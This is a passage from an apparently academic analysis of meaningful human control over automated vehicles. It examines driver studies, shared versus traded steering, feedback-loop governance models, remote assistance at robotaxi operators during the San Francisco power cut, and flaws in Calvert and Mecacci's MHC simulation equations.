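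Suryana and colleagues searched the transcripts for words about accelerating, braking, changing lanes or staying in lane that occurred within 20 words of terms such as "safe" or "trust". They then read each passage and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The table shows their counts summed over the four driving tasks.

| What the driver expressed | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
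|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

The pattern looks very strong, particularly in the second row, but part of it is due to the method. The driver's feeling and the evidence about the car both came from the same few sentences, and someone who felt unsafe when the car braked is unlikely to add that it braked just as they wished. The figures also count passages rather than people, so a talkative driver could appear several times. People who volunteer to test unfinished software on public roads are probably more tolerant of its mistakes than most drivers.

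The more informative passages are the 13 in which drivers felt safe although the car did not do what they wanted. Seven were about braking. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another braked if the car approached a stop sign too fast. These drivers felt safe because they trusted themselves to correct the car's errors. Other drivers assumed that the car's choice was better than their own, for example when it moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be.

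Suryana and colleagues count the braking cases as failures to track the driver's reasons, which is correct for the car alone. But the tracking condition also covers the driver. If the driver reliably corrects the car's braking, the two together may respond properly to the reason for stopping. Whether drivers can do this reliably depends on their attention and reaction times, which supervising tends to worsen, and their confidence in their own reactions doesn't show how quickly they react.

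### Two ways of sharing a steering wheel

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and automation, measuring both what drivers did and what they reported. In haptic shared control, both steer at the same time, and the driver can feel through the wheel how the automation is steering. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stops steering when the driver applies more than a slight torque (0.2 N m), and gradually resumes once the driver has eased off for a second.

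The participants were 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community in Delft. They wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, repeatedly overtaking slower vehicles with traffic coming towards them. They could steer but not brake or accelerate. After one manual run, each participant completed four runs in each mode. At some point in every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened.

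Shared control did better than traded control on several measures. Drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations sooner, had a time margin before collision about a third of a standard deviation longer, and used less peak force. The study detected reactions somewhat differently in the two modes. With shared control it looked for the driver and automation pushing against each other, and with traded control for the moment the driver gained authority. Some of the large difference in reaction time may therefore come from the measurement. The smaller difference in time margin does not have this problem.

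The loop models would predict this advantage. A driver whose hands are already on a moving wheel never fully leaves the steering loop, so has less to do to re-enter it. Neither mode was state of the art, though, and a traded-control system that warned its driver might have narrowed the difference.

The researchers also tested whether the driving data could stand in for a driver's sense of control. After each run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as whether they had sufficient control and whether the car understood their intentions. The study tested 15 predicted links between these ratings and the data. Only one held. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This link (*p* = 0.001) remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because one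 success in 15 could easily be chance.

The car in this study followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand and did not adapt to the driver. Participants felt understood when the recorded path happened to suit them. A rating of this kind can show that the car's driving suits the driver, but a car can score highly without responding to any of the driver's reasons.

Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to report more control. The evidence for this link is weaker (*p* = 0.014) and would not remain significant after the same statistical correction. One explanation is that a late reaction requires a larger, more noticeable correction, which feels more like being in charge. If the link is real, designers who relied on drivers' ratings could end up preferring a system in which people intervene later.

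### What driving data and ratings say about responsibility

Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, draws on both the interviews and the simulator study. It concludes that driving data can capture aspects of tracking in particular events, but that behaviour alone is not enough to infer tracing.

The steering data illustrate the first half of this conclusion. When the driver pushes left and the automation pushes right, the automation is not responding to at least one of the driver's proximal reasons. Sensors can record when this happens, for how long and how strongly, but not who had the better reason. In the simulator, the driver always did, because the researchers had programmed the automation to fail. On a real road, the same opposing forces could occur because the car was keeping its driver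 from moving into an occupied lane. The data include more distal reasons only if somebody has entered them, as with a truck's destination.

For tracing, the difficulty is one of principle, because measurements such as steering force are not evidence of what a driver has accepted. The two Level 2 drivers, for example, had different attitudes that did not show in the data. In the simulator study, neither how often drivers intervened nor how far they departed from the automation's path predicted how responsible they felt. That could be because the study, with only 24 participants, lacked statistical power, but a larger sample would not resolve the difficulty of principle.

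An alternative is to ask drivers. Participants in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* rated the statement "I felt responsible for the driving task", and the ratings were fairly high in both modes. Their written answers suggest they felt responsible because the researchers had told them before the experiment to intervene whenever the automation behaved unsafely, and they took this seriously. Overtaking made them feel more responsible, while an empty straight road or a steering wheel that forced them into a manoeuvre made them feel less so. These themes are tentative because the two researchers who coded the answers initially agreed on only 38 of 57 items.

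The ratings show that people readily accept responsibility assigned to them, but not that the assignment was fair. The participants had no brake pedal, yet might have felt responsible for a collision that braking would have prevented. The study notes that a person can feel in control with little ability to affect the outcome, and that its question concerned awareness of responsibility rather than whether responsibility for an outcome could be traced to the driver.

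A low rating is more conclusive than a high one, because a driver who sincerely reports no responsibility for watching the road does not meet the tracing condition, whatever else they know. A driver who gives the highest rating has met only part of the condition, so an assessor would still have to ask what the car fails to detect and measure how quickly the driver can take over when it misses something.

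In a proposition defended alongside the dissertation, Suryana claims that operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The simulator participants' answers about overtaking and empty roads suggest the same. If the proposition is right, a Level 2 car becomes harder to supervise as it gets better, because each uneventful trip gives the driver less reason to feel responsible. Making the trip seem more dangerous might restore that feeling, but it would not help the driver of a following truck who has 1.5 seconds to take over.

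## Slower loops through designers, remote staff and regulators

When a driver has too little time to correct a car, other people may still be able to, either by changing the car before the trip or by helping it remotely. Calvert and colleagues illustrate the first route in their Operational Process Design diagram, which shows how experience on the road can lead to changes in the car. The diagram accompanies their Integrated System Proximity framework, which they call a static picture of a dynamic system.

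### From a bad encounter to a new design

An automated car is at the centre of the diagram, with two possible controllers: the automated driving system and a human driver. Around the car are other traffic, the infrastructure, the vehicle's designers, government and regulators, and society. "Designers" covers anyone who works on any part of the car. The outer loop has four steps:

1. The car encounters other road users and infrastructure, and people judge the encounter to be good or bad.
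2. News of a bad encounter reaches the designers directly, or reaches society, which puts pressure on government and regulators.
3. Regulators respond with policy or legislation, or by talking to manufacturers.
4. The designers change the car through a new design or a software update. Regulators can also act on drivers, for example by requiring training.

If we read this as a feedback loop, the encounters supply the measurement, human reasons supply the target, and the designers are the controller. The weakest part is the comparison between measurement and target. Cruise control only has to subtract one speed from another, but here somebody has to notice the encounter, judge that it was bad, and decide that the car needs to change. Calvert and colleagues describe a bad encounter as only a possible trigger for change but don't specify how bad it has to be before anyone acts.

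The target includes a safety margin, the buffer *b* in their rule that the system's reasons should approach human reasons plus *b*. A larger buffer requires the car to detect problems further ahead. Accounts of the slowest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment differ, but Calvert and colleagues put it at 26 seconds here, compared with an average of about 6. A car that gave 26 seconds' notice would have a buffer of 20 seconds over the average, but at 30 m/s it would have to recognise the need for a takeover 780 m ahead instead of 180 m. A request for confirmation doesn't require the car to look as far ahead, but somebody has to be free to answer.

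### Learning on the road and changes from outside

Calvert and colleagues distinguish two main ways a car or driver can improve. In implicit proximal updating, the driver or the software learns on the road. For example, either might leave a larger gap after nearly hitting a car that braked hard. In explicit distal updating, someone outside the car who has some responsibility for it makes a deliberate change. The table includes the two remaining combinations, which Calvert and colleagues mention but set aside because designers cannot rely on them.

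| | Proximal | Distal |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | A driver learns from a near miss | A change to the road, made for another reason, happens to improve control |
| Explicit | A driver switches on a speed limiter | A manufacturer updates the software, or a regulator requires training |

In an experiment by Shaw and colleagues, which Calvert and colleagues cite, drivers who had only an operating manual took almost ten times as long to return their full attention to driving as drivers with specific training.

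The two kinds of updating can also overlap. General Motors applied for a patent on a system that would coach drivers during a trip while learning their abilities. The company's engineers would design the system deliberately, but it would learn on the road.

Calvert and colleagues define implicit proximal updating as learning that increases meaningful human control, but experience can also reduce it. A driver whose car completes a hundred trips without trouble may learn to stop watching. Software that learns from experience gets better at what its designers chose to optimise, such as detecting objects, but Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that it can achieve that objective and still behave in ways far from what people have reason to want. The outer loop therefore has to include checks on what the car and driver have learned, as well as on what the designers built.

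### Mercedes, Tesla and the distracting screen

Calvert and colleagues illustrate the diagram with two manufacturers that made the same kind of correction by different routes. At Mercedes-Benz, feedback went directly from the road to the designers. In 2021, the company discovered that some of its cars could show television and the internet on their screens while moving. It reported the fault to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), recalled the cars and changed the system.

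At the end of 2020, Tesla made video games playable on the central screen of a moving car. It said the games were only for passengers, but nothing stopped a driver from playing while the car was steering itself. After a media outcry, NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2021 that covered more than half a million cars. The following week, Tesla made the games unplayable while the car was moving. This time the feedback went through society and a regulator before it changed the design.

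The two companies also had different kinds of error to correct. Mercedes had not meant its screens to work this way, so its cars were missing the company's own target. Tesla had meant the games to work in a moving car, so its cars were meeting their target, like the cruise control that held 100 km/h in fog. Tesla changed the target only after outside pressure. Its case is therefore the stronger argument for a regulator, while Mercedes' case shows that a manufacturer can correct an error by itself when it already accepts the right target.

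Tesla's correction was also quick once it began. The games had been available for about a year, but the company locked them about a week after the investigation opened. Nearly all the delay came from noticing the problem and deciding to act, so faster software updates would have made little difference. Calvert and colleagues know of no accidents caused by the games or the television. They also point out that both corrections removed a distraction but did not solve the underlying problem that people with little to do stop paying attention.

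### TNO's four loops and the bow-tie

A loop that begins with a bad encounter can correct a fault only after it has caused harm or come close. The Dutch research organisation TNO has proposed a scheme with more checking beforehand. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, describe a Socio-Technological Feedback Loop made up of four nested loops:

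- **Governance:** legislators, lawyers and ethicists settle laws and principles.
- **Design:** designers and developers decide how people and AI will work together.
- **Configuration:** users set constraints on the system or restrict where they use it.
- **Operation:** users allocate tasks or operate the system remotely.

Elands and colleagues wrote for armed forces, but their scheme is easy to apply to a driverless taxi. A legislature requires vehicles to stop for school buses, engineers decide how the taxi will recognise one, the operating company chooses which streets to serve, and its staff deal with problems during the trip. Each loop sets limits for the loop inside it. This arrangement resembles the cascade in the lane-keeping example more closely than Calvert and colleagues' diagram does, although the outer loops supply rules and options rather than a stream of numerical targets.

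A team of stakeholders first assesses how the system could cause unintentional harm. It then records the relevant goals and values, and may turn them into a "harm model" that the system can use. The team tests the system, for example in simulation, and approves it only if people would have meaningful control. Periodic checks follow. Elands and colleagues admit that no institution yet exists to judge whether the team represents everyone it should.

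Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) propose a wider model in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. Its layers range from a person and a machine through organisations and societies to the whole Earth. They borrow the bow-tie shape from safety analysis in the chemical industry. A critical situation is at the knot, with the events leading up to it on the left and its consequences on the right.

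The most useful distinction Flemisch and colleagues draw is between direct and indirect control. People exercise direct control when they see what is happening and respond while they can still affect it, and indirect control when they make decisions in advance. For example, officials write rules of engagement that soldiers or machines apply later and a court may examine afterwards. Traffic law affects an automated car similarly. Flemisch and colleagues warn that the effects of indirect control become harder to predict as situations grow more complex and more distant in time, until most people would no longer call it control. They use "tactical" in the military sense, for the most direct kind of control, whereas Michon calls his most direct level "operational".

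The table interprets each model as a feedback loop.

| Model | Sensor | Target | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert and colleagues | Good and bad encounters on the road | Human reasons plus a buffer | Separates learning on the road from outside changes, without durations |
| Elands and colleagues | Tests before use and periodic checks afterwards | Goals and values that stakeholders write down | Different for each loop, without durations |
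| Flemisch and colleagues | What people and machines perceive at each layer, and later evaluation | Situations that the people affected regard as good | Separates direct from indirect control, without durations |

Engineers could not use any of these models to work out whether a correction would arrive in time. Flemisch and colleagues describe theirs as "a rough mindmap" that is not precise about time. Engineers have to estimate the delays from actual services.

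### What remote staff decide

Driverless taxis and trucks add another loop through staff who can help a vehicle remotely. In February and March 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other American operators described this work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. At all seven companies, staff mainly give advice, and the software decides whether it can follow that advice safely. Most of the advice concerns Michon's tactical level, as the examples in the table show.

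| Level | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Strategic | Change the destination or a waypoint (Tesla) |
| Tactical | Approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area (Motional) |
| Operational | As a last resort, drive the car directly at up to 10 mph (Tesla) |

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, has a tool that lets remote staff move a stopped car at 2 mph out of a fast lane, but had used it only in training. Apart from this, its staff leave the operational level of control to the software.

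Remote staff would be too slow to do much more than advise the software. In its letter to Markey, Waymo put the average time between a request and the advice at "a matter of seconds". If that meant five seconds, a car at 30 mph would travel 67 m while it waited. The network causes little of this delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The software keeps driving in the meantime, and it usually resolves the question before anyone answers.

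Direct driving is far more sensitive to network delay, which helps explain Tesla's speed limit. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car moves 4 m at 30 mph and 1.3 m at 10 mph.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half worked in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). An assistant answers one car's request, then returns to a pool to wait for the next, rather than watching the cars continuously.

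By contrast, control-room staff monitor driverless metros continuously. Calvert and colleagues attribute the metros' good safety record partly to this monitoring and partly to tracks that keep other traffic away. But operators who supervised automatic positioning systems on ships described their job as "99% boredom and 1% panic". Waymo's staff avoid that boredom by answering requests one at a time. However, the loop closes only when a car detects that it needs help, so a car that misjudges a situation with high confidence will not send a request.

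Designers can also use requests for help to find what to improve. According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 per cent by 2026, after the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. These figures are shares, so part of the fall could be due to growth in other kinds of request. Motional also uses staff-reviewed routes as training data. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff help.

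The companies do not describe this work as meaningful human control. Calvert and colleagues mention control-centre employees among the people who could satisfy the tracing condition, but they wrote before the two incidents below. This section applies their model to those incidents by treating them as feedback loops.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

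The cars' rule was to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, and so many did so at once that the resulting backlog left some waiting long enough to add to the congestion. As the power cut went on, Waymo suspended the service in the area and instructed its cars to pull over and park.

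A backlog can grow quickly. If ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. If the rate doubles to 30, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 15 minutes to reach an assistant, even if the network delivers each message in a fraction of a second.

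The delay in this loop therefore depends on how many cars need help. A power cut can cause especially long delays because it makes thousands of junctions unclear at once, whereas an ordinary obstacle usually affects only a few cars. Cars that stop to wait could also lengthen the delay by creating traffic that other cars need help with.

Waymo's confirmation checks were a buffer in Calvert and colleagues' sense. The company had introduced them "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Pausing to check is probably safer than guessing for a single car at a dark junction, but many cars pausing at once can block the streets for everyone, including emergency vehicles. A designer who sets *b* with only one car in mind may therefore choose badly for a fleet.

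One remedy is to reduce the number of cars when staff are overloaded. According to Zoox's letter, the company monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Waymo's suspension had a similar effect, but came after the backlog had formed.

Waymo also changed the software. By the following Tuesday, 23 December, it had announced an update that would give all its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) confirms the date. This was explicit distal updating by the direct route, from the road to the designers. It also reduced a safety margin by an amount that the company chose.

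Such decisions raise the question of whether a company should set the target alone. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, discuss a more extreme case, in which designers let cars break traffic rules because human drivers do. They object that designers would be taking over decisions that belong to legislators. Treating a dark signal as a four-way stop doesn't break traffic rules, so the objection applies less strongly to Waymo's update. But other road users also bear the risk if the new margin is too small.

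### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote advice can also be wrong even when it arrives quickly. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a National Transportation Safety Board investigation found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether network delay had made the information out of date, but does not establish either.

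The incident casts doubt on the companies' main safeguard, which is that the software will reject unsafe advice. This safeguard should work well when a suggested path has a cyclist in it, because the car can detect the cyclist itself. It is less reliable when the car asks for help because it cannot interpret a scene, since it will then struggle to check the answer. For example, the road past a school bus may be physically clear even though the law forbids using it.

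The tracing condition is also harder to apply here than the companies suggest in their letters. They insist that the software is always in control of the car, which may be true of the steering, but software cannot take responsibility for a mistake. An assistant who spends a few seconds on one question might reasonably expect the car to reject a bad answer, while an engineer might expect the assistant to give a good one. If each relied on the other, the result would resemble the gap between the programmers and the commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example.

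Training can narrow this gap. Waymo's letter describes teaching its assistants what the software can do, testing them on each type of request and withdrawing their certification immediately after a mistake. These measures address whether assistants understand the system, but not whether they or anyone else at the company accepts responsibility for what the car does with their advice.

### What regulators can see

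In the United States, operators must report crashes to NHTSA under its Third Amended Standing General Order, and NHTSA publishes the reports. Zoox and Waymo say they do not ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of events confidential, though Waymo says some other companies do. Zoox also has reporting and training duties under a federal exemption for its vehicles, and follows California's requirements for training remote staff.

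Crash reports are a limited sensor because they miss problems that do not cause a crash, such as a car illegally passing a school bus or a queue of cars waiting for advice from remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance, including for how much network delay is acceptable. It announced in a press release (2026) that the senator would introduce legislation covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, network delay and reporting.

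The reporting requirement looks more valuable than the limit on network delay. A faster network would have done little for cars stuck in a backlog in San Francisco. With figures on how often cars request help and how long they wait at the busiest times, a regulator could see a backlog developing before it blocked the streets.

### How long a correction takes

The table compares the delays in some of the loops. The steering figure comes from the earlier example of a gust of wind.

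| Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Steering back after a gust | 0.3 seconds |
| Advice from Waymo's remote staff | Seconds on average, longer when many cars ask at once |
| Waymo's software update after the power cut | 3 days until the company announced it |
| Tesla's lock on video games | About a year after their release, and about a week after the investigation began |

A slow correction can still be useful, since one update can prevent the same failure in thousands of cars. But it comes too late for the event that prompted it, and the fault may recur while people work on a solution. In early 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a fault that appeared once every million miles would occur about twice during a three-day correction and about 200 times during one that took a year.

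Rare faults also take longer to discover. The same fleet would take about 25 weeks, on average, to encounter a fault that appears once every 100 million miles. Waiting for that first occurrence would be a poor way to find a fault that could kill someone.

After the power cut, Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argued that regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly" (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Such a demand would be indirect control in Flemisch and colleagues' sense, and meeting it would require the kind of testing before use that Elands and colleagues recommend. For example, a company can simulate simultaneous requests for help from hundreds of cars.

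## A simulation that puts numbers on control

A simulation can test whether a car responds to human reasons only if someone first expresses those reasons as numbers. Calvert and Mecacci attempted this in their 2020 paper. They wrote equations for a few parts of their two taxonomies, one for each part, and had a simulated car learn to overtake a cyclist.

The car is at Level 4, so it decides when and how to overtake. It meets the cyclist 200 times on a two-way city street. Each encounter lasts up to 60 seconds, divided into steps of 0.1 seconds. The cyclist rides at 4 m/s (14 km/h), and the car's target speed is 12 m/s (43 km/h). The cyclist weaves from side to side, partly at random, so a gap that is wide enough when the car pulls out may close before the car has passed. If the cyclist moves into the car's path, the car records a "bad experience".

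### The equations

The score for meaningful human control (MHC) has no unit and is a simple sum:

MHC = Tracking + Tracing.

Tracking is also a sum, of a tactical reason and a strategic one:

Tracking = *R*(safe) + *R*(dur).

*R*(safe) measures how well the car is satisfying the reason not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe, and *R*(dur) measures how well it is satisfying the driver's wish for a short journey. Because the numbers measure satisfaction rather than the strength of the reasons, *R*(dur) falls while the car is stuck behind the cyclist.

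Safety depends on the car's speed *v*, its distance *w*(cyc) from the cyclist and its distance *w*(CL) from the centre line:

safety = [log(*a*₁ × *w*(cyc)/*v*) + log(*a*₂ × *w*(CL)/*v*)] / *b*

*R*(safe) = max(min(safety, 1), 0).

The second line keeps the score between 0 and 1. Calvert and Mecacci chose a logarithm because the danger of driving close to something falls quickly as the distance grows.

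The duration reason depends on the time *T* that the car takes to pass the cyclist, and on how far its speed is from the desired speed *v*₀:

*R*(dur) = *c*₁/ᶜ√*T* + (1 − *c*₁) × (*v*₀ − |*v* − *v*₀|)/*v*₀.

Tracing is a product of knowledge and capacity:

Tracing = *Kn* × *Cap*

*Kn* = *d*₁ + (1 − 1/*k*ʰ) × (1 − *d*₁)

*Cap* = *d*₂ + min(1 − *q* × *B*/*k*, 1) × (1 − *d*₂).

Here *k* is the number of encounters so far and *B* is the number of bad experiences among them. Finally, the car overtakes when *D* is above zero:

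*D* = 2 × *Kn* × *Cap* × *R*(safe) − *R*(dur).

The car goes when the safety score, scaled by the car's knowledge and capacity, is higher than *R*(dur), its current satisfaction of the duration reason. The longer the car waits, the lower *R*(dur) becomes and the lower the safety score it needs. Calvert and Mecacci first state this rule without the factor of 2, then add it to balance the two sides, noting that it has no physical meaning. The factor does halve the safety score that the car needs.

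While it waits, the car keeps choosing the distance and speed that give the highest tracking score. It also adds a centimetre to its distance from the cyclist for every bad experience so far. The table gives the remaining values.

| Symbol | What it sets | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁, *a*₂ | Sensitivity to the two distances | 1 |
| *b* | Scale of the safety score | 5 |
| *c* | How quickly waiting lowers *R*(dur) | 3 |
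| *c*₁ | Weight of passing time against speed | 0.8 |
| *d*₁ | Knowledge at the start | 0.4 |
| *h* | How quickly knowledge grows | Not reported |
| *d*₂ | Base level of capacity | 0.5 |
| *q* | Weight of bad experiences | 2 |

With these values, the formula for capacity reduces to 1 − *B*/*k*, the share of encounters without a bad experience. The upper limit of 1 inside the formula has no effect, because *B* cannot be negative. A lower limit would have been more useful, because without one capacity can fall to 0 if every encounter goes badly, although its base level is supposed to be 0.5.

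The missing value of *h* is a bigger problem, because nobody can reproduce the car's learning curve without it. After ten encounters, knowledge would be 0.94 if *h* were 1, but only 0.52 if *h* were 0.1.

### A safety score that is always zero

The safety formula does not work with the published values. Calvert and Mecacci treat the car and cyclist as points and subtract their widths from the lane, which leaves 1.2 m. The cyclist normally rides 0.5 m from the kerb, so there is 0.7 m between the cyclist and the centre line. A car in the middle of that gap has 0.35 m on each side. At 12 m/s, distance divided by speed is 0.35/12, or about 0.03.

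The logarithm of any number below 1 is negative. With natural logarithms, each of the two terms is about −3.5, so safety is −1.4 and *R*(safe) is 0. Slowing down does not help enough. Even if the cyclist rode along the kerb and the car had 0.6 m on each side, safety would be positive only below 0.6 m/s, which is too slow to overtake a cyclist riding at 4 m/s.

If *R*(safe) is always 0, *D* equals −*R*(dur), which is negative at any speed the car would use. The car would follow the cyclist for a minute, 200 times in a row, without ever overtaking or having a bad experience. But Calvert and Mecacci report that their car did both, so the program they ran must have differed from the printed formula or its values.

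The units may explain this. If the program measured distances in centimetres and speed in metres per second, the ratio would be 35/12, or 2.9, and safety would be 0.43. This is only a guess, but it produces sensible scores and lets the reader follow the car through an encounter.

### One encounter by hand

Suppose the car is in its tenth encounter and has had one bad experience, and that *h* is 1. Its knowledge is 0.94 and its capacity is 0.9, so tracing is 0.85.

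To pass, the car has to gain 12 m on the cyclist: 5 m of following distance, 5 m for its own length and a 2 m buffer. At 12 m/s it gains 8 m every second, so passing takes 1.5 seconds. *T* is this time plus any time spent waiting. In the simulation, the speed stayed at the desired 12 m/s, which makes the second term of *R*(dur) equal to 0.2. Suppose also that the cyclist starts 0.9 m from the kerb and drifts back towards it.

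| Time waited | Cyclist's distance from kerb | Room on each side of the car | *R*(safe) | *R*(dur) | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.9 m | 0.15 m | 0.09 | 0.90 | −0.75 |
| 1 s | 0.7 m | 0.25 m | 0.29 | 0.79 | −0.29 |
| 3 s | 0.5 m | 0.35 m | 0.43 | 0.68 | +0.04 |

After three seconds, *D* is just above zero and the car pulls out. Its tracking score at that moment is 0.43 + 0.68 = 1.11, and adding 0.85 for tracing gives an MHC score of 1.96. The timing depends on *c* being the index of the root, which is a cube root here. If *c* multiplied a square root instead, the car would pull out after one second.

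By the same calculation, the car becomes bolder as it learns from experience. Suppose it has waited long enough for *R*(dur) to fall to 0.5. In its first encounter, with tracing at 0.4, it would need a safety score of 0.63, which takes 57 cm of room on each side. In the tenth, it would accept a score of 0.30, or 25 cm. The extra centimetre for each bad experience barely offsets this. A person who learned more about how cyclists weave might well want to leave more room instead.

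### What the simulation found

Calvert and Mecacci report that as the car gained experience, bad experiences became rarer, it overtook sooner, and its MHC score rose. They attribute the rise to the combined improvements in safety, passing time, and the car's knowledge and capacity.

Part of this rise is built into the equations, because knowledge grows with the number of encounters, whatever happens in them. If *h* were 1, knowledge would rise from 0.4 to almost 1 over the 200 encounters, even for a car that made the same mistake every time. If *h* were 0.1, it would reach only 0.65. Without the value of *h*, we can't tell how much of the higher score came from better driving and how much from the number of encounters alone.

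The paper is also inconsistent about time. According to the results, the car passes the cyclist more quickly as it gains experience, but according to the discussion, travel time increases and contributes to a higher MHC score. If the formula is right, the discussion must be wrong, because a longer *T* lowers *R*(dur). This is probably a slip, but it concerns one of only two human reasons in the model.

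Calvert and Mecacci did not compare their car with any other, so their results can't show that the MHC score made the car drive any better. They argue that a comparison would not be valid, since conventional risk assessments miss ethical risks that are hard to quantify. That may be true of societal values, but they left those out of the simulation. The two reasons they included are easy to measure in other cars. They could have given a second car a fixed rule, such as never overtaking with less than 50 cm to spare, and counted its bad experiences and waiting time over the same 200 encounters.

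It is also unclear what the idea of meaningful human control contributed to the driving. Within an encounter, the car maximises only the tracking score, a compromise between safety and time that engineers can program without any theory of responsibility.

### The car's experience in place of a person's

In the simulation, Calvert and Mecacci assume that the driver or the designers are aware of their role, so they leave moral awareness out of the equation. The other two factors, knowledge and capacity "of the vehicle/driver", both come from the car's record of encounters, and no person in the model learns anything.

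The tracing condition is about a person's understanding, and the simulation's definitions of knowledge and capacity replace it with something quite different. A car that has overtaken 200 cyclists may be good at overtaking them, but its passengers could be asleep and its engineers might never have looked at the record. These measures are therefore better evidence of how well the car performs than of whether anyone could answer for what it does. An engineer who studied the record would learn something about the car's limits, and the model could have included the engineer's knowledge as a separate quantity.

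The substitution could even reverse the result. Worries about responsibility gaps began with machines that learn, but in this model the car's tracing score rises as it learns more.

### An overtake without feedback

Calvert and Mecacci assume that the car satisfies all operational reasons, meaning those concerned with carrying out the manoeuvre. Once it has decided to overtake, it does so "blindly", without reconsidering, and checks only afterwards whether the cyclist got in the way.

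This leaves the innermost loop open. The car in the worked example starts with 35 cm between it and the cyclist, and takes 1.5 seconds to pass. Closing the 5 m following distance alone takes 0.6 seconds, or six time steps, in which the car could have checked whether the cyclist was moving outwards. The car gets feedback about the cyclist's movement during the overtake only between encounters, through implicit proximal updating. A bad experience lowers the car's capacity and adds a centimetre to its future passing distance, which is too late to help the cyclist whose movement led to the change.

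How often the cyclist gets in the way depends on another missing detail. The weaving follows a sine wave that reaches 0.6 m to either side, plus a random movement of up to 0.2 m:

*w* = 0.6 × sin(−*t*/5) + 0.2 × *M*,

where *M* is a random number between 0 and 1. Calvert and Mecacci don't specify whether *t* counts seconds or time steps. If it counts seconds, the wave moves the cyclist by at most 18 cm during the overtake. If it counts time steps, the cyclist can swing by nearly 1.2 m, the full width of the modelled lane.

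The harm in this scenario occurs during the manoeuvre, after the car has decided to overtake, so simplifying the operational level is less reasonable here than in a model of how a car decides when to overtake. A car that could abandon an overtake would respond better to the reason for keeping the cyclist safe, but the simulation cannot represent such a car.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the minimum

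The most serious problem is that Calvert and Mecacci add tracking and tracing together. They acknowledge that adding the two with equal weights is arbitrary, and maintain that no evidence supports or contradicts it. But it contradicts the theory they are applying, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as separate necessary conditions. Unless someone properly understands a system and accepts a role in it, people lack meaningful control of it "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it is.

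Calvert and Mecacci use the same kind of argument at a lower level of their model. They multiply knowledge by capacity because knowing how to drive does not help a driver who cannot move or give instructions. By the same logic, a tracking score should count for nothing when tracing is absent.

Two hypothetical cars show how much the choice matters. Car A responds very well to people's reasons, but nobody understands it or accepts responsibility for it. Car B responds moderately well, and one of its engineers understands both the car and her own responsibility well. For the product and the minimum, the table halves the tracking score so that the scores for both conditions run from 0 to about 1.

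| | Tracking | Tracing | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Car B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The sum ranks car A higher, although nobody satisfies the tracing condition for that car. The product and the minimum both give car A zero. The sum also effectively gives tracking more weight, because the tracking score is the sum of two reasons and can approach 2, while tracing cannot exceed 1. Doubling the tracing scores to correct for this would reverse the ranking, with 1.8 for car A and 2.4 for car B.

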